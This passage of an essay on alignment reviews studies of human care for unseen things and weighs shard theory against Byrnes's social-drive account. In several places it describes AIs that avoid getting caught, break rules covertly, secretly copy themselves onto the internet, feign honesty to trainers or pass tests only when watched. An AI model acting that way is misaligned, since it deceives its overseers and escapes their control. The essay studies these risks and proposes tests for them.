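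She may simply like the charity's thank-you letters, or want the neighbours to see that she looks after the grave. The letters and the neighbours' good opinion are proxies, so researchers studying what motivates people need contrast cases, just as the robot's trainers did.

### Paying for causes

Moll, Krueger and colleagues (2006), in *Human Fronto-Mesolimbic Networks Guide Decisions about Charitable Donation*, put 19 people in a brain scanner and showed them the names of real organisations concerned with issues such as children's rights, abortion, nuclear power and war. Each person could take home up to $128. In some trials, saying yes cost them $2 and gave the organisation $5. In others, saying yes gave them $2 and the organisation $5, so anyone who opposed its cause had to give up $2 to block the donation. The choices were anonymous. Participants gave up between $21 and $80, with an average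 of $51, or 40% of the total.

Some reward areas deep in the brain became active both when people received money and when they donated. Another area, which also responds when people look at their own babies or partners, was more active when people donated than when they received money. So a cause that somebody knows from a one-line description can activate brain areas that also respond to money and family. This doesn't show that people value the cause itself, since the good feeling of being a donor would presumably activate the same areas.

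Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, tried to separate care for the recipients from pride in giving. They gave 19 women $100 each and showed them transfers to a local food bank. The women could accept or reject half of the transfers, while the other half were mandatory, like a tax. People can't take much pride in a payment they didn't choose, yet activity in the ventral striatum, one of the reward areas, rose with the amount the food bank received from the mandatory transfers.

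The researchers then used the women's responses to the forced transfers to predict their choices in the voluntary ones. Ten of the women had responded more strongly to the food bank's gains than to their own, and they agreed to give 58% of the time, against 31% for the other nine. Pride in giving seems to matter too, because the women were about 10% more satisfied with transfers they could refuse. The women refused 55% of the voluntary transfers that would have cost them money.

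Nineteen people is a small sample to split into two groups, and a later study of adolescents, *Neural reward related-reactions to monetary gains for self and charity*, confirmed only half of the pattern. Adolescents whose reward areas responded more to their own gains gave somewhat less (a correlation of −0.175), but the response to the charity's gains did not reliably predict giving (0.102). Díaz-Gutiérrez, Boone and colleagues (2024), in *Neural asymmetry in aligning with generous versus selfish descriptive norms*, found that donations also rose or fell with what participants learned about other people's giving.

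Another gap in these experiments is that the women in the scanner saw the food bank's gain on a screen, so they might have valued the news of the gain more than the food itself. Wills are a better test, because the giver will be dead before any of the money arrives. Bequests make up about 8% of charitable giving in the United States. A person can still enjoy the thought of a bequest while alive, but that enjoyment depends on caring about what happens after death, so it can't easily be the whole explanation.

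Living people also care about the dead. The American military spends more than $100 million a year searching for and identifying the remains of people lost in past wars. Much of this is for surviving families, but the work also covers wars so old that few close relatives are left.

The usual evidence that people care about justice is an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004. One player divided some money with another, and a third player, who had no stake in the division, could pay to have the first player fined. Almost two thirds of these bystanders paid to punish unfair divisions, and they paid more when the division was more unfair. The experiment gave bystanders little to do except punish, so it probably overstates how much they would punish unfairness in a pub or on a bus.

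In 2014, Oliver Hauser and colleagues reported a game that tested whether people would leave resources for future players. Groups of five could take units from a shared pool, and if a group took more than half, the next group found the pool empty. When each player decided alone, the pool almost always ran out, mainly because a minority took far more than their share, but it lasted when the group voted on how much to take. Most players were therefore willing to leave something for later strangers who could never repay them. Those strangers were other participants playing a little later, though, so the result may not extend to people in the year 2200.

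### Values that people refuse to sell

Moll's participants gave up $2 at a time, but people won't give up some things for money, or say they won't. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) had 43 people choose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs. Some pairs were trivial, such as being a Coke drinker or a Pepsi drinker, while others were about believing in God or being willing to kill an innocent human being. For each answer, participants could then name a price from $1 to $100 for signing a document that stated the opposite, or refuse to sell.

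On average, participants sold 58.6% of their answers, but one person sold 8.1% and at least one sold everything. Most either asked for $1 or refused to sell, with few prices in between. When the researchers repeated the questions 6 to 14 months later, participants gave the same answer 96.4% of the time on the values they had refused to sell, and were less consistent on the others. They gave right and wrong as the reason for 73% of their choices on unsold values, compared with 28% on the rest.

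Berns and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 people. Values that the participants did not sell were associated with more activity in two areas that earlier work had linked to judging right and wrong and to recalling rules. The researchers concluded that people handle such values by looking up a rule instead of weighing costs and benefits.

Refusing to sell an answer cost participants less than it appears. Each was paid the average over all their answers, sold and unsold, so selling one more for $50 would have added about 80 cents. Participants also only had to sign the statements, not act on them. Someone who won't sign a statement that he would kill an innocent person may care about innocent people, or about never having signed such a statement. The experiment measures the second more directly, as the researchers accept, since they chose integrity as a stand-in for sacredness.

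Other researchers have asked people about much higher stakes. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Their ratings averaged 6.61 out of 7 for the values they held sacred and 3.8 for others, and their sacred values were stable after six months. Giving a high rating requires no sacrifice, but some people who talk like this do go and fight. As the review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions, studies of this kind chose participants for their extreme views, so they show how far devotion to an abstraction can go but give little evidence of how common it is.

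### The original and the copy

If a person values a thing itself and not how it looks or feels, a perfect copy shouldn't satisfy them. The psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested this by showing children aged three to six a machine that seemed to copy any object, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and a helper behind a screen put in a replica. With an ordinary toy, the children had no preference between the original and the copy. But a quarter of them refused to let the machine copy the toy or blanket they took to bed every night, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

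The results with the ordinary toys show that the children didn't simply think copies were worse. In a second experiment, six-year-olds saw a metal goblet go into the machine. Those told that it was special because it was silver thought the copy was worth just as much, while those told that it had once belonged to the Queen thought the original was worth more. Hood and Bloom (2008) write in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* that young children form attachments that don't depend on any property they can perceive.

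Adults do something similar. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 people in the United States and India to imagine a machine that made exact copies. Each person rated one object and its copy on how much each would sell for, how much they would like to own it, and whether it belonged in a museum. These were the average ratings out of 100.

| Object | US, original | US, copy | India, original | India, copy |
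|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| President Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Indian respondents cared less than Americans about whether a particular person had made or worn an object, and their preference for the original sweater could have been due to chance. Kennedy may have meant less to them. In a repeat with 609 people, the sweater belonged to each respondent's own favourite celebrity, and the Indian preference for the original was clear but still smaller than the American one. The two groups agreed about the bone and the rock.

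No test could distinguish the bone from the copy, so its history is even harder to detect than what Ruth wants, for which her face and words give at least some evidence. This also complicates the idea of a physical target, because a robot that valued diamond would treat two identical stones as interchangeable, but a widow would care which one came from her engagement ring. The ratings are weaker evidence than the children's choices. Respondents learned the original's market price beforehand, and one of the three questions was about money, so a person might have rated the copy low only because other people would.

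The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a version of the test in 1974 that replaces a whole life. He asked readers to imagine a machine that would give them any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all happening. He expected them to refuse, and took this as a sign that people want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. Most people say they would refuse. In a survey Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84% declined, and in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 77% said no and 13% said yes.

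Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. He asked students to suppose that they had always been in the experience machine and could now leave or stay. When told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% said they would stay. When told nothing about their real life, 46% would stay, and when told they were really a rich artist in Monaco, 50% would. So much of people's usual refusal to enter the machine seems to come from a preference for the life they already have. But if people cared only about experience, it's hard to see why about half would leave a life that was going as well as before. Some may have been curious, or have found it hard to imagine a fake life that was as good.

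Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter the experience machine. The pill leaves a person's friends and surroundings in place, so the preference may reflect a concern for real things, but a dislike of tanks and wires would explain it equally well.

Together, the copies and the machine suggest that many people, perhaps most, care to some degree about what is real behind the appearance, but will give it up if reality is bad enough. Ruth decided to let the letters from her invented friend in Canada continue, which would not make her unusual by De Brigard's figures.

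### After people leave a religion

Demski's believers in ghosts were a thought experiment. The closest real-world case is people who leave a religion. The psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues have studied what these people keep from their former religion.

Their main paper, *Religious residue* (2021), drew on samples of 3,071, 1,626 and 31,604 people. Young (2020) reports in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* that the first two samples came from the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, and that about a fifth of the people in the first had once been religious but no longer were. In all three places, people who were still religious described themselves as the most helpful towards others, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious.

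In the second study, people could give part of their payment to Save the Children. The groups ranked in the same order, so they differed in behavior as well as in how they described themselves. People could also offer 5 to 15 minutes for an extra survey. Believers offered more time than the other two groups, with no sign of a group in between. The third study followed registered voters in New Zealand from 2009 to 2017. Volunteering was about twice as common among religious people as among others, and in any year a person was much more likely to leave religion and continue volunteering than to leave and stop.

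Young points out that participants in the first two studies had to state their religious identity first, which may have reminded believers and former believers how religious people are meant to behave. Van Tongeren doubts that this mattered, since there were many other questions. She also notes that plenty of people without a religion volunteer. Somebody who has run a food stall for ten years may continue because it has become part of who they are. The New Zealand figures would be more informative if compared with the rate at which people who stay religious give up volunteering.

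Several other studies find the same order. *Religious Identity and Morality* measured how strongly people endorse five broad kinds of moral concern, using samples of 312, 957 and 2,071. Endorsement was highest in believers, lower in former believers and lowest in people who had never believed. DeWall and Van Tongeren's *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously* reports a religious residue in what people like to buy, based on three studies with 2,214 participants.

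Political views follow a different pattern. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) pooled eight samples, with 11,017 people from three countries, and found that former believers were more liberal than both believers and people who had never been religious. Among adolescents and young adults followed over time, leaving religion predicted a move in the liberal direction. If values simply faded once their support had gone, former believers would fall somewhere between the other two groups. Perhaps they were more liberal than both because some had left over politics in the first place, or were reacting against what they had left.

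This is weaker evidence about collapsing world models than it first appears, because people can leave a religion and still believe in God. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Americans with no religious affiliation were absolutely or fairly certain that God exists. Many of Van Tongeren's former believers may have left a church but kept the part of the model that their values depended on. Others may have stopped believing years before they stopped calling themselves religious. Most former believers also had religious parents, so their upbringing could explain some of the difference between them and people who never believed.

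People who leave a religion usually seem to keep the values they learned in it, though these values tend to weaken, some more than others. This is closer to Demski's hopeful case, in which people stop believing in ghosts but keep the rule against lying, than to the case in which they give up everything at once.

### Numbers, single victims and slavery

The evidence so far mostly suggests that people care about things they cannot sense, but some studies cast doubt on this. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil with nets to keep migrating birds from drowning. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

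Turner's trainers used gambles to make the diamond robot care about how many diamonds it got. On this evidence, people would fail the same kind of training. They seem to respond to the idea of a bird dying in oil, largely regardless of how many birds die.

The respondents' answers can be partly defended. People don't have a hundred times as much to spend when a hundred times as many birds are in trouble, and a respondent may reasonably take the question to mean "what would you give to this sort of cause?" Surveys that describe the good more carefully often do find that people will pay more for more of it, and the economist Richard Carson listed over thirty such surveys in the 1990s. But the amount people will pay commonly rises far more slowly than the quantity of the good.

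The pattern extends beyond money. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge programmes that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People rated a programme more highly when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000.

Psychologists have often argued that people care more about one person with a name and a face than about many without. In an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, participants had just earned $5 and could give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, perhaps because the statistics weakened their concern for Rokia.

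This result has not held up well. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.05 between presenting a single identified victim and people's willingness to help, which explains about 0.25% of the variation in willingness. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with 1,004 people and found no effect. Donors in the original experiment knew Rokia only through a photograph and a paragraph, so even that experiment compared two kinds of description. If the effect is as small as it now looks, people are about as willing to help strangers described by a statistic as those described by a story, which is mildly encouraging for care that works through a model.

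Slavery is the hardest case, because the suffering was in plain view of the people who accepted it. Ships took about 12.5 million captives from Africa across the Atlantic, and for centuries people who thought of themselves as decent lived among slaves, owned them and defended the practice. A commenter on Byrnes's work said that for most of history almost nobody objected. The slaves objected, and there were always a few others who did, such as Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop who preached against owning people in the fourth century. But the commenter is right about most free people in most places.

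British opinion on slavery changed first among people who did not see it. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, with about 390,000 signatures. Very few signers had ever seen a plantation, but they had read pamphlets and looked at a diagram of captives packed in a ship. The planters, who saw slavery every day, mostly fought to keep it.

The planters had money at stake and most of the petitioners didn't, so this is hardly a fair comparison of seeing suffering with reading about it. Still, it suggests that whether people think the sufferer counts matters more than whether they can sense the suffering. A robot's concept of flourishing could likewise leave out someone its cameras show clearly.

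### How strong, how common and how lasting

Moll's participants gave away 40% of money that an experimenter had just handed them. Americans as a whole have given around 2% of their disposable income to charity for decades. Roughly a quarter of that goes to religion, some of it to local buildings and choirs that the givers themselves enjoy, and only about 5% goes to international causes. Ordinary people's care for distant strangers is therefore real but rather weak. It can lead them to fund a cataract operation or two, but it seldom changes how they live.

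Studies that report only an average can make it look as if all people care a little, when some care a lot and others hardly at all. The least willing of Berns's participants sold 8% of their answers and the most willing sold all of them, and the women who gave to the food bank varied almost as widely. Only a few hundred Americans a year give a kidney to a stranger, which involves surgery, weeks of recovery and no payment.

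In this evidence, the values that people won't sell are the most stable, at least over 6 to 14 months, perhaps because people seem to hold them as rules. The amounts people will give are much less stable. They change with what others give, but hardly change with how many will benefit. No study here followed the same people from firm belief in something, through discovering that it didn't exist, to what they valued afterwards. The New Zealand survey comes closest, but it asked about volunteering, which people can continue without deciding whether there is a God.

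## How such care could arise, and whether a trained agent would share it

When Ruth was born, she had no concept of a cataract, a charity or a court, and her genes can hardly have contained one. She still came to care about patients she will never meet. Turner and Pope think that cases like hers are evidence about how to train an AI. In the summer of 2022, shortly before they published shard theory, they reasoned roughly as follows:

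1. Genes cannot refer directly to concepts that a brain learns later.
2. People nevertheless come to care about such concepts.
3. Genes must therefore produce this care indirectly, through fairly simple reward signals and a brain that learns.
4. An artificial agent that learns in a similar way could come to care about such concepts too.

The studies of donations, copies and wills support the claim that people care about such things, though most care only weakly. The claims about genes, reward signals and artificial agents are less certain.

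### Whether genes can refer to a concept

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner compares genes to developers who want an AI to value trees and plan to have a program count the trees in its world model. They can't write that program before training because they don't know which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. Turner thinks the same holds for genes and brains. The world model is probably in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which probably starts out with random connections. Even the area that processes language varies from person to person. So genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid, or circuits that detect thoughts about family or when somebody else has higher status.

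Genes can specify circuits that respond to sensory input, because the nerve cells from the eye are in predictable places. Such a circuit might trigger reward at the sight of a cute face.

Turner considers whether the concept of a person might get around the obstacle by always forming in about the same place relative to simpler visual concepts, so that a circuit could detect it there. But the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently, so their circuit would be aimed at the wrong place, and they would lack whatever care for others depended on it. Turner concludes that no such circuit explains why people care about each other. He first put the chance that genes can reach several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

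One reader suggested that genes could encode something like a handful of compressed pictures of trees, and that the brain could later find the cells that respond to them most strongly. This is similar to Byrnes's idea of finding "human flourishing" in an AI by playing it videos. Another reader pointed out that older parts of the brain controlled the body long before the cortex evolved, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the body's signals. The mere thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can therefore set off an old fear response. Turner replied that he expected some of this to happen but knew of no evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

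The example of blindness is evidence against a circuit that relies on a concept being in a fixed location, but not against one that learns the location. A blind child's brain could learn from voices and touch which thoughts concern people, as a sighted child's brain could from faces. Genes may therefore not need to specify where a concept is, as long as they provide enough cues for a circuit to learn its location.

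### How simple the reward signals are

According to a comment on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory based on behaviour genetics, describing the brain's innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode (a program written in plain words), while describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions. People have only about 25,000 genes but about 100 trillion connections between brain cells. These are guesses, but they support the claim that innate signals are much simpler than the values people end up with.

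They are still far more complex than the rewards in Turner's plan, which depend mostly on whether the robot approaches a diamond. If some of those thousands of lines are about other people, the human example doesn't show that a simple reward would make an agent care about what Ruth wants. Even a liking for diamonds may depend on those lines, since people want diamonds partly because others admire them.

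Genetic differences also partly explain differences in political attitudes, and critics have asked how this fits with Turner's argument. It fits fairly well, because genes could affect how a brain learns, or how strongly it responds to particular rewards, without encoding anything about political parties. Mathematical ability is heritable too, but nobody thinks genes contain arithmetic. Byrnes notes that identical twins raised in different towns in the same country are about as similar in personality as twins raised together. He adds that if Nelson Mandela had had an identical twin who spent his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, the twin would probably have had quite different goals.

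If small inherited differences in the signals can noticeably change what people value, trainers who build such signals into an agent have to get the signals' strengths about right.

### Byrnes's account of social drives

Byrnes agrees with Turner that much of the brain learns from scratch. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), his paper on how people come to feel compassion, friendship and spite, distinguishes this part from older areas whose workings are genetically specified, such as the brainstem and hypothalamus. He asks how the older areas could respond to anything the learning part has learned about other people.

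He hypothesizes that the older areas contain simple detectors for faces, human voices and certain kinds of touch. A predictor learns which thoughts tend to occur when these detectors respond. It can then trigger the same reaction to the thought of a person, even when nobody is present.

Byrnes tests the idea with a thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button that would prevent 100,000 people from ever contracting HIV, but would also put a speck of dust in the eye of an intelligent alien so far away that no signal from it could ever reach him. Nobody will ever know what he did, and he presses the button. Omega comes back every day with a worse offer. By the tenth day, the button would vaporise a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, and Byrnes refuses to press it.

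He compares himself with an AI whose trainers reward only its outward behaviour, so it learns to avoid getting caught. It starts by breaking small rules, much as Omega starts with a speck of dust, and eventually it might secretly copy itself onto the internet.

Nobody would catch Byrnes either, but if he pressed the button he would know that the aliens were dying, and he says that thinking about it would feel as real and immediate as stubbing a toe. On his account, this displeasure is a negative reward, so his brain reinforces refusing. The AI's reward depends only on what its trainers can observe, so a harm they never observe doesn't change the reward, and the AI still benefits from breaking the rule.

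The aliens have no faces and speak by gurgling, so Byrnes's innate detectors probably wouldn't respond to them even if he met one. His reaction must come from the learned predictor, and this raises the question of why the predictor doesn't unlearn it. Suppose *g* is how strongly the predictor reacts to the thought of a person, and *s* is 1 when the innate detectors register somebody and 0 when they don't. Each update is

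g ← g + α · (s − g)

where α is the learning rate. Let *g* start at 1 and α be 0.1. If Ruth's predictor updated every time she read about patients abroad, whom she can't see or hear, *g* would fall to 0.12 after twenty readings. Byrnes suggests that the brain sets the learning rate to zero when nobody is present. In that case *g* stays at 1, and Ruth continues to care.

This pause in learning is the most speculative part of the account. Byrnes seems to infer it mainly from the fact that most people don't gradually learn to cheat their absent friends. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that he had wrongly linked such pauses with kindness in general. A pause can preserve a phobia just as well, as when someone stays terrified of harmless garden spiders after meeting thousands of them. He now thinks the important feature of the alien example is that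 the reward depends on the right thing, his belief about whether the aliens are happy.

The reward for Ruth's robot would similarly have to depend on what the robot believes about Ruth, so its developers would need to find that belief inside the network and read it correctly. They would not need to do this if Turner and Pope were right that ordinary rewards are enough.

### Care that comes from culture and argument

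The commenter who brought up slavery in the discussion of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* instead proposes that people get most of their morality from culture, extend it by reasoning, and may accept a conclusion before they feel it. Someone might accept an argument against eating pigs years before bacon stops smelling good. The commenter also notes that few people object to eating meat, despite the suffering involved. If morality came mostly from innate compassion, more people presumably would.

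Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, takes a similar view in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). He thinks people's values are mostly social constructions, made up of associations between words and ideas in the learning part of the brain. In an exchange about status, he accepted that gaining it is rewarding in itself, as eating is. But he didn't think this drive directly explains nearly everything people do, because they also act on more complicated values that they hold in words.

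Byrnes makes two replies to the commenter. First, he thinks people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, which is why they copy the habits of people they admire, whereas language models absorb it by learning to predict text. Second, he argues that every moral movement draws on something innate. Concern for distant strangers draws on compassion, and hatred of foreigners draws on other drives. Nobody campaigns about whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves, because no innate drive makes people care about it.

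The leaves example is a good argument that culture can't make people care about just anything. It doesn't show that innate drives determine what people end up caring about, and Byrnes agrees that this is complicated. Compassion was presumably as common in 1700 as in 1800, but over that century British people read and argued about slavery, and many turned against it. The two accounts fit together fairly well for people, with drives supplying the motivation and culture much of its direction. But they lead to different expectations for an agent that has read everything and lacks the drives.

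### An agent trained on text and then on reward

Suppose a model first learns from human writing and then receives rewards for what people see it do. The three accounts suggest roughly the following.

| Account | What the text supplies | What the rewards then do | How the agent treats someone nobody will hear from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and Pope | Concepts of people and of what they want | Strengthen whichever of these concepts guided the rewarded actions | Well, if the early rewards favoured the right concept |
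| Byrnes | The concepts, and at first human-like behaviour | Teach it to avoid getting caught | Worse as the rewards continue |
| Culture and reasoning | Moral ideas, and ways of extending them | Help to turn the ideas into motives | As well as the writing it learned from recommends |

Current models don't yet settle whether a trained agent would share this care. Byrnes credits their good behaviour mainly to imitation, while the commenter would credit the moral ideas they have picked up. The commenter would rather have a being with the morality of Claude Opus ruling the world than a randomly chosen human. Byrnes expects later systems to rely more on rewards. Byrnes also expects competition to favour AIs that are determined and willing to bend rules, because AIs will have to get things done while adversaries try to manipulate them.

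A test modelled on Omega's offers could help to separate the accounts. Researchers could take a model that has learned from text and, at several points during its reward training, offer it chances to gain something by harming a stranger. Asking the model what it would do isn't enough, since it has probably read many thought experiments, so the harm would have to be a side effect of ordinary work. For example, an agent that orders Ruth's groceries might save her ten pence by sending another customer's delivery to the wrong street, with nothing in the records to show why. The rewards would depend only on Ruth's order. If the agent misdirected more deliveries as training went on, that would support Byrnes's account. If its behaviour stayed the same, that would support the other two accounts without distinguishing between them.

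A second comparison could do that. Turner and Pope would expect two agents that had read the same text to differ if their early rewards had favoured different concepts. On the cultural account, agents would differ mainly if they had read different things. An agent that had learned only from writing by slave owners would be a grim but informative case.

### Building the drives into an agent

If Byrnes is right, developers may have to build something like human social drives into an agent. His 2026 notes on how this might be done focus on two. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure or displeasure of thinking that a friend feels good or bad. Approval Reward is the pleasure of thinking that someone you like or admire thinks well of you. He would leave out their counterparts for enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

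Byrnes doesn't think sympathy would be enough. An AI that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, which is an extreme version of giving Ruth a drug instead of company. He argues that in people, the wish for approval counteracts this by growing into pride in being a certain kind of person, such as one who is honest and respects other people's wishes. Sympathy would still overwhelm everything else if it were strong enough, and would do nothing if it were very weak. He expects that some strength in between would work but doesn't know what it is.

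One risk is that the agent cares about the wrong set of beings. It might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Human detectors reliably include family members and exclude bacteria, but they vary a lot in between. Some people care about flies, while others regard bees as little machines until they read an essay or their friends start to care. Byrnes adds that whether people open themselves to someone's suffering or shut it out depends partly on which feels better. This might explain why slave owners were so little moved by people whose faces they saw every day, since sympathy would have been uncomfortable and expensive.

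For an agent, Byrnes leans towards detectors tuned only to people, reasoning that most people want animals treated well, at least when they have to sacrifice nothing for it, and that the agent would respect this. This approach is simple, but it would make animals' treatment depend on human wishes, which the commenter considers badly inadequate.

The other main risk is that human decency depends on a balance of power. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time and presents it as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, which works because getting caught is at least conceivable. A far more capable AI could make plans in which getting caught was practically impossible, and nothing would hold it back. People with unchecked power often behave badly.

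The optimist answers that people also want to look good to Jesus, or to a cartoon character, and they don't plan to brainwash the cartoon character into liking them. Byrnes also examined his own honesty. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he is hardly bothered by annoying someone with public disagreement if he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct and fears failing at that, rather than fearing other people's displeasure. He thinks such motives can survive a large imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions.

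The conditions depend on where the pride comes from. Byrnes describes Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might learn about wine to win the approval of friends who admire people who know about it. Or he might love wine, come to admire others who love it, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes expects an AI that took the first route to learn how to seem honest to its trainers, since their approval depends on how it seems to them. He has more hope for the second route. An AI that disliked being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who explain things truthfully, and then take pride in doing so itself.

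He admits that this sounds like a convoluted way to get an honest AI, and that he isn't sure how liking something leads to taking pride in it. Even if the approach works, it suits honesty better than concern for what people want. An AI that loved working things out might tell Ruth the truth about her friend in Canada without caring much whether she wanted to know.

Byrnes also considers a slower failure, in which an agent that respects people's norms but wants them to feel good gradually shifts those norms towards a life of drugged contentment. The optimist replies that an agent proud of its conduct would notice the pattern and object to it. That seems possible, but people's norms have changed a great deal over the centuries without anybody intending the result. Byrnes's favourite plan is built around a truth-loving AI that would study the risks from other AIs and advise people about them.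 He says he hates it and expects it to fail, but every alternative he can think of seems worse.

### Noticing only the people who care

All three accounts try to explain how people come to care, so they start with people who do. One commenter on the alien example thought that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing the button however bad the offers became. The commenter also thought that fear of getting caught explains more of human behaviour than Byrnes allows, and that people behave well partly because they depend on one another. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness as proof that a mind can be kind and makes no claim about how many people are.

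For Turner and Pope's purpose, one kind person is in a sense enough, because some process in that person's brain and upbringing must have produced the kindness. Supporters of their inference find the variation in how caring people are encouraging. Finding the most caring person in a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection makes so much difference, they argue, someone who understood the process could take it much further. They add that no bird can lift a ton, but aeroplanes can, using the principles that keep birds in the air.

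The comparison assumes that we can recognise the caring person, but people who seem kind may never have met Omega. Byrnes once asked a chatbot for rulers whom absolute power had not corrupted. It named Marcus Aurelius, the Indian emperor Ashoka and Nelson Mandela, among others, and Byrnes says he doesn't know much about any of them. Even if they all deserve their reputations, a short list from more than two thousand years suggests that the process seldom produces such people, or that they seldom become rulers.

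Developers who train many copies of an agent and keep the best would have the same difficulty. Suppose that 1% of the copies care about people they can't see, that all of these pass a test of caring, and that 5% of the others pass by behaving well while somebody is watching. Out of 10,000 copies, 100 caring ones and 495 others would pass, so a copy that passed would have about a one in six chance of caring. Training more copies wouldn't improve those odds, but a better test would, and so would a training process that produced caring agents more often.

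Byrnes next plans to study why people differ so much. He assumes that much of the variation comes from the same innate drives varying in strength, and he will compare his theory of those drives with what psychologists know about personality. If that works, developers could learn which drive strengths tend to produce someone who truthfully shares what they know and respects other people's preferences, rather than having to copy the average person.
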